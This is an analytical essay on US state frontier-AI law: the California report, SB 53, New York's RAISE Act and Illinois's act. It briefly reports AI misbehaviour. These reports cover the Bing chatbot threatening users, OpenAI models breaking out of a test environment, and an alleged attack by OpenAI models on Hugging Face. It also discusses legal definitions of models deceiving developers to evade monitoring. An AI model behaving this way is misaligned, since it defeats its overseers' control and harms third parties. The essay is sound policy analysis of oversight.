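Bommasani and colleagues took most of their historical evidence from the internet, tobacco and energy. They used the internet to show that early decisions are hard to reverse. Its designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another, and researchers were warning about weak computer security in the 1970s. In 1988 a Cornell student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a self-copying program to count the machines on the network. He lost control of the program, which compromised 5–10% of the machines within a day. The internet's insecure design remained after a court convicted Morris.

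The California Report on Frontier AI Policy concluded that governments should build in safety early, and that if they don't, courts will have to deal with new technologies case by case after the damage. It was less careful about the cost. It said the missed opportunity costs the United States "millions of dollars annually", but put consumers' losses at 0.9–4.1% of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions. It acknowledged that the early design brought great benefits, but did not estimate how much of them stricter security would have sacrificed.

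The tobacco case is about companies that hide what they know. By the 1950s, studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. The manufacturers' own research confirmed the harm, but in public they emphasised uncertainty and called for more studies. One executive wrote that "doubt is our product". The first compulsory warning, in 1966, stated only that smoking "may be hazardous", and companies blocked stronger ones, including a skull and crossbones proposed in South Dakota. In 1998, after years of lawsuits, the largest companies settled for at least $200 billion over 25 years.

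Bommasani and colleagues added that weak federal rules had overridden stronger state efforts to control tobacco. The comparison was pointed in June 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

The energy case shows that a simulation can accurately predict harm long before the harm is obvious. Exxon researchers modelled global warming with an accuracy that a later study put at 63–83%, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. "The California Report on Frontier AI Policy" argued that independent assessors could have given governments this evidence much earlier.

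They also cited the Stern Review, a British government study which estimated that unchecked climate change could cost 5–20% of GDP a year, and that reducing emissions would cost about 1%. If these figures described a simple bet, and action prevented the whole loss, it would be worth paying for whenever the probability of the loss was above:

1% ÷ 5% = 20% on the lower estimate, or 1% ÷ 20% = 5% on the higher one

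People could disagree a lot about the probability and still agree to act. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy gives no comparable figures for AI, so its readers cannot make the same calculation.

All three warnings proved right, so they are limited evidence about AI. A government also needs to know how often similar warnings were wrong, and what was lost by acting on them. In the 1970s, for example, biologists feared that moving genes between organisms might create new diseases. They adopted strict safety rules, then relaxed them when the danger did not appear. Some commenters thought the draft neglected failed policies. Others objected that AI companies are more open than tobacco companies were, since many publish safety reports voluntarily.

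The California Report on Frontier AI Policy acknowledged that AI companies may have different motives, and it included some examples of successful regulation. American regulators required seat belts in new cars in 1968 despite the industry's opposition, and the belts have since saved thousands of lives a year without making cars less useful. But the report noted that a seat belt protects the driver who wears it, whereas nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society.

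The cases better support the narrower conclusion that companies may know more about their products than they tell the public. That is a reason for outside scrutiny even if the products turn out to be safe.

### Trust but verify

Bommasani and colleagues used the phrase "trust but verify" for a policy that draws on AI companies' expertise but lets outsiders check their claims. The phrase was Ronald Reagan's motto for arms control agreements with the Soviet Union.

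The report first calls for more *disclosure* from companies about where they get training data, how they assess and reduce risks, how they protect their models from theft, and how people use the models after release. It cites an index, which Bommasani and Liang helped compile, that scored 14 major developers on openness. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for measures to reduce them, and 15% for a model's effects on society.

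*Outside testing* would check what companies disclose. The California Report notes that many companies' terms of service prohibit safety research, so a researcher who gets a model to produce something dangerous risks losing access or even being sued. It recommends legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith. This would make it easier for researchers to volunteer, but it would not require companies to submit to testing, whereas SB 1047 would have made audits compulsory.

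*Whistleblowers* can reveal what neither companies nor testers report. Most existing protections cover people who report illegal conduct, but a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. The California Report suggested that lawmakers consider covering such cases. Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, wanted to protect anyone who discloses a risk to public safety, even if the company has broken neither the law nor its own policy. Their broader protection suits a field in which experts disagree about what conduct is safe, because an employee may notice a danger that no policy mentions.

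Bommasani and colleagues proposed an incident reporting system for harmful events after release. Developers would have to report certain events, and users could report them voluntarily. The list of events would start short and precise so that important reports would not get lost among trivial ones. Reports would go to agencies that already regulate the relevant field, which might be able to act without new powers. Bommasani and colleagues admitted that people often fail to report even when the law requires it, as has happened with bad reactions to vaccines.

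Such a system works best for harms that happen often enough to reveal a pattern. It is less useful for a catastrophe, which might be the first event of its kind, unless smaller failures come first and someone recognises them as warnings.

Together, these recommendations amount to a rule for gathering information. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy argued that companies could disclose much more at little cost, because they already collect most of the information for their own use. It also acknowledged a concern about "transparency washing", in which companies publish documents and nothing else changes. To address this, it called for a plan for using the information, but did not provide one.

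### Which developers to cover

The writers compared four kinds of threshold for deciding who must follow a rule.

| Threshold based on | When a developer can know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company, such as its number of employees | At any time | Small companies can build powerful models |
| The cost of the model, such as training computation | Before training | It is a poor guide to danger |
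| The model's results on tests for dangerous abilities | After training | Experts don't agree which tests to trust |
| The model's impact, such as its number of users | After release | The developer of an open model may not know |

The measures most closely related to danger are available only after a model has been trained, so a law that requires precautions before training, as SB 1047 would have done, can't depend on them. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that lawmakers should not use training computation alone, and that if they used it at all, it might work best as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. They also wanted regulators to be able to change both the threshold and the measure it is based on.

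Comments on the draft were divided on this subject. Arnold and colleagues were more enthusiastic, calling compute thresholds an "excellent" first filter and tests of models' abilities a promising complement. The two positions would probably lead to similar laws.

### Advice without a bill

Bommasani and colleagues declined to argue for or against any particular bill. In May 2025 the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, in *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), had described the risks from frontier models as "speculative and remote" for the moment but potentially catastrophic, and asked how the legislature should weigh them. The California report told legislators how to learn more about the risks, but not how much weight to give them in the meantime.

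This restraint helped the report win support from people who had disagreed about SB 1047. The news site CalMatters reported that both Senator Wiener and a technology industry group praised the March draft. Koji Flynn-Do, whose organisation had supported SB 1047, thought there was "something for people on both sides". But Jonathan Mehta Stein of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, an advocacy group, complained that the draft's main advice to California was to wait and see. Daniel Kokotajlo, another supporter of SB 1047, called the draft progress but wanted more specific proposals.

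Stein's complaint was partly fair. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warned that the opportunity to govern AI well might not last, and that if the most worried experts were right, the cost of inaction would be "extremely high". A reader who took that warning seriously might expect more than disclosure and protection for researchers. But legislators used the report as the basis for SB 53, a disclosure law, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), so they did not treat it as a reason to wait.

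### When is the evidence good enough?

The report also contributed to an argument about "evidence-based" AI policy. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024), published five days before the veto, had cited the dispute over SB 1047 as a sign that experts lacked an agreed body of evidence. Li was one of its 17 authors. They argued that "highly committal" policies, a term they did not define, should meet a high standard of evidence, because a major law based on a poor understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. They also called for more research, greater transparency and an early warning system that would combine laboratory tests with reports of real incidents.

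Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that demanding too much evidence before regulating can make the evidence harder to get. Companies decide what to reveal about their own failures. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report explaining what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study harms that are easy to measure, and many have worked for or received money from companies that regulation would affect.

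Rare disasters cause a further problem, because a good safety record can mean very little. Casper and colleagues gave the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. Suppose a shuttle has a one-in-ten chance of exploding on every flight. The probability that it survives nine flights is:

0.9⁹ ≈ 39%

Nine safe flights therefore don't rule out a very high risk. Neither do several years without an AI catastrophe, especially if the models keep changing.

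Casper and colleagues also drew on the history of tobacco and fossil fuels. They printed three quotations calling for more evidence, about smoking, climate change and AI, and invited readers to guess which was about AI. That one came from a letter to Newsom by Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress. The similarity between the quotations is a good reason to be suspicious of calls for delay, but it doesn't show that Lofgren was wrong, because someone who honestly thought the evidence was weak would use much the same words.

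Casper and colleagues criticized the 2024 statement more specifically. They noted that five of its authors, including Li and Liang, had undisclosed ties to AI companies. They also found its proposed milestones too vague. One milestone was a taxonomy of AI risks, although researchers had already published one.

Casper and colleagues based their own solution on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. *Process* regulation, which they compared to nutrition labels, governs how developers work. They accepted that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation. But they considered it a reason to adopt process regulation immediately, since registration, risk assessments and incident reports would improve that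 understanding. They listed 15 process measures and judged that, in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and the United States one.

They also used this distinction to defend compute thresholds. Banning a harmless model because of a crude threshold may be an expensive mistake, but requiring the developer to register it only creates some unnecessary paperwork.

Process rules are not entirely neutral. One of the 15 measures would let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors, and Casper and colleagues hoped that the prospect of comparison would make companies more careful. A sceptical developer could reasonably reply that such a rule would change what it builds as well as what it documents. Casper and colleagues answered that a democracy should not protect itself from information, and that stricter rules would follow only if the information persuaded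 lawmakers to adopt them.

By June 2025 the two sides had a lot in common. The California report recommended disclosure, outside testing, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, all on Casper and colleagues' list. Its writers treated the lack of evidence as a reason to require more evidence, and used the examples of tobacco and fossil fuels to explain why. The two groups had also been in contact, as Casper and colleagues had thanked Bommasani for discussions about their paper.

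They still differed in emphasis. The California report advised policymakers to focus on *marginal risk*, the danger a model adds beyond that of search engines and other existing tools. This avoids blaming AI for information that anyone could find in a library. But Casper and colleagues pointed out that estimates of future marginal risk are always somewhat speculative. They quoted Martin Casado, an investor who wanted no new kind of regulation until people understood the marginal risks of AI. Applying the idea that strictly could postpone regulation indefinitely.

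Neither group settled how much evidence would justify a binding limit. The 2024 statement had suggested a "blueprint" matching possible developments, such as a model gaining a particular ability, to policy responses. The hope was that people could agree on the responses even if they could not agree how likely the developments were. Such a set of triggers might have helped California decide how to act on the information the report recommended collecting, but the report did not include one.

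## SB 53, California's disclosure law

Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Senator Wiener wrote both bills. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. It omits SB 1047's proposed ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 is therefore an information-gathering rule, and it largely follows the recommendations of the California Report on Frontier AI Policy.

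In the law's opening findings, legislators wrote only that "there is concern" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, without mentioning that experts disagree. But in September 2025, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told legislators that experts disagreed considerably about the risk from rogue or deceptive AI, partly because the body of evidence was small, though growing.

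### What counts as catastrophic

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage to property. In that incident, the model must do at least one of three things:

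- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Legislators excluded harm from information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and did not count falls in share prices as damage.

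The qualifying words exclude a cyberattack that a person directs with a model's help, because such an attack has human oversight. An earlier version of the bill had covered models that could "assist in" an attack.

"Material" is harder to interpret because legislators attached no probability to it. Suppose a model has a 0.01% chance of causing an accident that kills a million people, or 100 deaths on average. A worried developer would call that risk material, but a sceptical one might call it too unlikely to count.

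SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. In 2024 Newsom objected that SB 1047 overlooked smaller models that might be just as dangerous. That objection applies at least as well to SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and exempts companies with less revenue from its main duties. Legislators acknowledged in the bill's findings that such companies might one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and that California might then need another law. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them.

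### A plan with no pass mark

A large developer's plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework, must describe how the company handles ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, and how it uses outside assessors. The framework must also cover the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

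A developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new frontier model. Every frontier developer has to give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outsiders took part. They can put all this in a system card, which most of them already published with new models. They also send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their risk assessments for models in internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

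The law does not require developers to reach a particular conclusion about catastrophic risk. Committee staff wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. A company whose leaders share Yann LeCun's optimism could write that it considers loss of control implausible and set its danger threshold at an ability it never expects to see, while one whose leaders share Roman Yampolskiy's fears could promise to stop work at the first sign of deception. Both could comply, but the state could enforce the second company's promise, which gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

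SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they made them in good faith and the statements were reasonable in the circumstances. Expert disagreement protects developers because a statement doubting the risk is hard to call unreasonable when eminent scientists would agree with it.

Under SB 53, California can penalise a company for not doing what it said it would do, but not for setting a low standard. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can tell a company that its reasons for accepting a risk are inadequate.

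### Which incidents the state hears about

Developers must report a *critical safety incident* to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law defines four kinds of incident:

1. unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that results in death or bodily injury
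2. harm resulting from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

Only the last of these covers near misses, and its final condition excludes many of them. Suppose that models deceive their developers outside tests 40 times in a year, and that one case in 50 demonstrates a materially increased risk. A law without that condition would bring the state 40 reports. The chance that SB 53 brings it none at all is:

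0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 45%

If the number of deceptions doubled the next year, officials might easily miss it. Developers also decide for themselves whether an incident meets the condition. A developer that finds loss of control implausible will rarely conclude that a deception has made it more likely, so the state will receive the fewest reports from the developers least worried about that risk.

A short list of events has advantages, as the California report argued, but a definition that mostly requires death or injury will miss many of the early warnings that a reporting system is supposed to collect. Several AI security incidents in 2026 fell outside SB 53's definition.

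### Whistleblowers and penalties

Employees can also tell the state what a company has not disclosed. SB 53 protects employees who report a violation of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. According to GovBuddy's copy of the law, if an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must provide "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. This is one of the few places where SB 53 puts a heavy burden of proof on developers.

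SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report illegal conduct. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) blames late amendments for narrowing the group.

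The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if the developer fails to publish a required document, report an incident, tell the truth or follow its own framework. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the biggest developers it is a far smaller share. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty does not apply to them.

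### What legislators took out

SB 53 began as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and the Senate passed it in that form by 37 votes to 0. In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener added the disclosure duties, citing the California report, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Legislators then weakened many of them before the final vote in September. The table compares the law with the version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered and strengthened that summer.

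| Provision | Summer 2025 | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Assessments of models in internal use | Published | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Theft of model weights | Report every case | Report if someone dies or is injured |
| Deception of the developer outside tests | Report every case | Report if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
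| Release of a model that poses a catastrophic risk | Publish the reasons | No separate duty |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue threshold | $100 million | $500 million |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 |

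Only the last change made the law broader. Committee staff wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The opponents included the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Newsom's administration also contributed to the changes, since Wiener thanked the governor for helping to "refine" the bill.

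Losing the audits probably matters most, because they would have shown whether companies followed their own frameworks, which is the main thing SB 53 lets the state enforce. Without them, the state depends on whistleblowers, its own investigations, and outsiders who read the published documents closely.

### Why former opponents accepted it

Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, endorsed SB 53. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025), she and the other two leaders of the working group said the law moved California towards the "trust but verify" principles in their report. She could endorse SB 53 without becoming more worried about catastrophe, because it avoids two of her objections to the earlier bill. It has no "kill switch", and it does not penalize a developer for what others do with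 its model if the developer follows its own framework and reports honestly.

Newsom's change of position is similar. He said that SB 53 struck a balance between protecting communities and letting the AI industry thrive, and his office described the California report as the "empirical, science-based analysis" behind it. But that report did not forecast when models would become dangerous, and SB 53's scope had much the same weaknesses as the earlier bill's. The two bills differ most clearly in how much they would require of developers, so that burden seems to have mattered more to him than the evidence.

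Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only cautious support, backed SB 53 outright. In a letter the committee printed, the company contrasted the bill's disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that in other states too, the strictest bills have failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice have become law.

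Some senators opposed SB 53, which passed the Senate 29 to 8 in the final vote, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Some of the agreement may also have been what Jacobson and colleagues call pseudo-consensus, because opponents of strict rules could accept SB 53 as a substitute for them. OpenAI lobbied against the bill in 2025, then said in August 2026 that the law should go further. One expert told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might want to prevent a catastrophe but could also gain from hindering its competitors.

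### OpenAI and its own rules

The law had its first public test in February 2026, five weeks after it took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The framework called for safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and the Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

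OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, had read the documents and disagreed that they were ambiguous.

The two sides were arguing about the meaning of a sentence that OpenAI had written, so neither had to show how likely the model was to cause a catastrophe. Courts settle questions of that kind all the time. In this respect SB 53 worked as intended, because it turned part of a dispute about danger into one about whether a company had done what it said it would.

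But the rest of the argument was about evidence. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it had relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment. It thought finding no sign of the ability was enough. The Midas Project wanted proof that the model lacked the ability, which it said OpenAI could not provide, and added that an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. SB 53 does not say who should bear the burden of proof when a company's framework doesn't specify it.

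In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published a new framework in May, promising to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. These are the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice makes it mandatory to assess. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

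OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. But according to the Midas Project, that framework has no assessment for loss of control. The omission was awkward because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment.

OpenAI could pay at most $3 million under SB 53 if a court found three violations. In February, the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. In November, the attorney general sued OpenAI under California's unfair competition and nuisance laws over an attack by its models on the platform Hugging Face. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies.

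### Too weak, or not worth the trouble?

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thinks SB 53 sets a very low "floor", because a company can choose its own safety plan and change it as needed. Moses objects that developers write most of the disclosures themselves, and that no California law sets a safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release. These gaps are serious for someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%.

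In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and the two trade groups called a $1 million penalty excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and asked that companies have 60 days to correct mistakes. They thought it unnecessary to send the state summaries every three months, and feared that criminals or foreign governments might steal them. They also objected to the whistleblower rules, arguing that researchers may disagree significantly about "what actions constitute risk", though such disagreement is also a reason to protect whistleblowers more broadly.

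Without an audit, outsiders have trouble telling whether OpenAI's missing risk tiers are a paperwork error or a real failure. A $1 million penalty might seem harsh if OpenAI had carefully assessed the risk of losing control of its models and forgotten to publish a number, but the omission would be much more serious if it had not done the assessment at all.

SB 53 probably places only a modest burden on frontier developers. Anthropic wrote that the law would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed. It argued that the law was still useful because competition might otherwise tempt companies to cut back on safety work and disclosure. This is plausible but hard to verify, because nobody can observe what the companies would have done without the law.

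Some invented numbers show how little SB 53 has to achieve to be worthwhile. If ten developers each spend $5 million a year on compliance, the total is $50 million. To justify that by preventing a $1 trillion accident, the law must lower the yearly chance of one by:

$50 million ÷ $1 trillion = 0.005 percentage points

To justify its cost to someone who puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at 20%, the law would need to remove only one four-thousandth of the risk. If the chance is 0.01%, it would need to remove half, which is a lot to expect from a disclosure law. A low cost therefore makes agreement easier, but a firm sceptic can still reasonably object.

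Brookings takes a more favourable view, describing SB 53 as a source of continuous oversight and a "duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate". The description of oversight is fair, since companies must keep updating their plans and reporting to the state, but Brookings overstates the duty of care. SB 53 contains no general duty of this kind, and legislators mentioned developers taking "due care" only in their findings, as something safety would partly depend on. However, SB 53 leaves other legal duties intact, so an injured person could try to use a company's broken promises as evidence of negligence.

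In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on how to put SB 53 into practice. Ziosi and colleagues describe the law as a way to ease the evidence dilemma by generating evidence for later policies. They say California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort the incident information it receives. They also want stronger outside evaluation, more information about serious incidents, and preparation for AI that fully automates AI research. They write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". It has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

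The advice describes a system in which officials check what companies tell them, but legislators removed the audits that would have provided much of that checking. Several contributors had experience that makes the advice useful, but they also had a stake in the subject and were partly judging their own design. The lead writer, Scott Singer, had been a lead writer of the California report. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led that report, contributed to both reports and had since joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, an adviser, had moved to OpenAI.

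Better evidence about the law's benefits may come in 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The summary will be anonymized and aggregated, and the public has no right to see the reports behind it. Researchers may learn how many incidents developers reported, but it will be hard to tell whether a low number means that little went wrong or that companies interpreted the definition of an incident narrowly.

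## The New York and Illinois frontier AI laws

In June 2025, three months before Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill. By March 2026, New York had replaced most of that bill with California's wording and dropped its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that copies much of the same text but adds a compulsory audit.

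### The ban that New York passed

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The version that both houses passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. It would have required them to publish a safety protocol, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

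They also could not deploy a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or from a model that committed a crime without meaningful human intervention.

SB 1047 had contained a similar ban, but New York's was tougher in some ways. Its definition of "deploy" included a company's own use of a model, except for training and testing, so a developer could not avoid the ban by keeping a dangerous model in-house. The attorney general could have sought an injunction, or a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, even if nobody had been hurt. But legislators did not define "unreasonable", and they did not give courts the list of factors to consider or the yearly guidance from a state agency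 that SB 1047 had provided.

Under the text of the ban, a company could have broken the law even if its tests had missed an unreasonable risk or its leaders sincerely believed that AI catastrophes were science fiction. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* describes the ban more narrowly, as applying when a company's own tests find such a risk.

New York's RAISE Act had no audit requirement when it passed. An earlier version required audits and protected whistleblowers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

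### How the ban disappeared

Governors of New York can agree to sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it afterwards. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole RAISE Act with SB 53, almost word for word, Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. Lapowsky wrote that a developer could then release a model that had failed its safety tests. But SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so a developer could not legally release such a model if its framework forbade it.

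Legislators won back parts of their bill in negotiations, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). They kept the 72-hour deadline and secured a new oversight office and a requirement that developers describe their safety plans "in detail", but they did not get the ban back. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 and, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026. The original bill was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after she signed it, so the ban may have been in effect for about a week.

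The amendments, published by the New York State Senate (2026), repeal and replace the June text. They drop the ban, and the closest remaining provision requires a company to explain how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model. The amendments also remove the attorney general's specific power to seek an injunction, and they define large developers by revenue, as SB 53 does, instead of by spending on computing power.

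Hochul gave two main reasons for the changes, neither of which depends on how likely a catastrophe is. She said in her approval message that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, 2025). She also wanted "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025).

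The first is a fair criticism of the ban, but Hochul could have asked for a clearer standard. The amended law lets the new office write rules, and legislators could have told it to define an unreasonable risk. The replacement text isn't very specific either, since its duties cover any "foreseeable and material risk" of catastrophe.

Industry groups had made the complaint about vagueness months earlier. Hedger (2025), writing for the trade association NetChoice in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, called the bill's standards "perilously ambiguous" and said that developers could not foresee every misuse. Hedger added that nobody holds a carmaker liable when a driver speeds. The June text partly met this objection by making a developer responsible for harm caused by another person only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor and the misuse was reasonably foreseeable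 and reasonably preventable. Another trade group, the Chamber of Progress, came closer to disputing the danger when it told Hochul that the bill lacked "any demonstrated urgency".

Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure* reported that Gounardes blamed the rewrite on pressure from technology companies and venture capitalists. They certainly applied some pressure. One lobbying group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz signed contracts worth more than $250,000 to lobby in New York in 2025. The American Prospect reported that Tech:NYC, an industry association that wanted the bill to resemble SB 53 more closely, and an investor who opposed the bill had recently held fundraisers for Hochul. But Bores had held one too, which raised $250,000, and Hochul's spokesperson denied that donations affected her decisions. Lapowsky's sources said Hochul's proposal went further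 than Tech:NYC had asked. SB 53 probably made the rewrite easier, because it gave her a finished text that the largest developers already had to obey.

The New York law's sponsors did cite the dangers of AI, but they used expert opinion selectively. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), they cited a "growing consensus among experts" that the opportunity to address severe risks might soon close. They quoted the International AI Safety Report's warnings about biological attacks and loss of control, but not its finding that experts interpret the evidence differently.

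### Deciding that a risk is acceptable

Unlike a disclosure law, a release standard requires someone to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Suppose a developer's model could help people make a dangerous pathogen, and its safeguards stop 99 out of 100 would-be attackers from getting that help. Under SB 53 or New York's amended law, the developer has to publish a truthful summary of its assessment and follow its own framework. A court can check whether it did both without deciding whether stopping 99 out of 100 is good enough.

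Suppose 100 would-be attackers try each year and one of them gets help from an AI model. Two experts agree on this and that a successful attack would kill a million people, but they disagree about how often someone who gets help would succeed. Under the June text, the developer would have had to decide that before release, and a court might have had to decide it again.

| Expert | Chance that the attacker succeeds | Expected deaths per year |
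|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| Worried | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |

If the model would also save 500 lives a year by speeding up medical research, the sceptical expert can call the risk reasonable and the worried one can disagree, yet both could approve the same transparency report. Legislators didn't say whether benefits should count, although courts often weigh a product's usefulness against its dangers in cases about defective design.

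The Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the attorney general would have had "extraordinary discretion" to determine what risk was unreasonable. The attorney general would have chosen which companies to sue, but a court would have decided whether they had broken the law. A cautious company might still have given up a release to avoid a lawsuit it would have won.

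The ban was also weaker than it sounds, because the attorney general would normally have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable. With two credible experts disagreeing as widely as these, the state could easily have lost. The EU's Code of Practice puts more of the burden on developers, who must explain to officials why they consider a risk acceptable.

A release standard is most useful when experts agree. If the safeguards stopped only 5 attackers out of 100, even the sceptical expert would expect 950 deaths a year, more than the lives saved. A company with an undemanding framework could still release that model under a disclosure law if it reported the results honestly. The June text would have given New York a way to block the release. Removing the ban therefore avoided arguments about the difficult cases but also removed protection in the clearest ones.

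### Illinois requires an audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026), after the Illinois House approved it unanimously in May (Varona, 2026). The Act has the same definition of catastrophic risk as the Californian and New York laws, and the same main duties: large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report critical safety incidents. It does not ban the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

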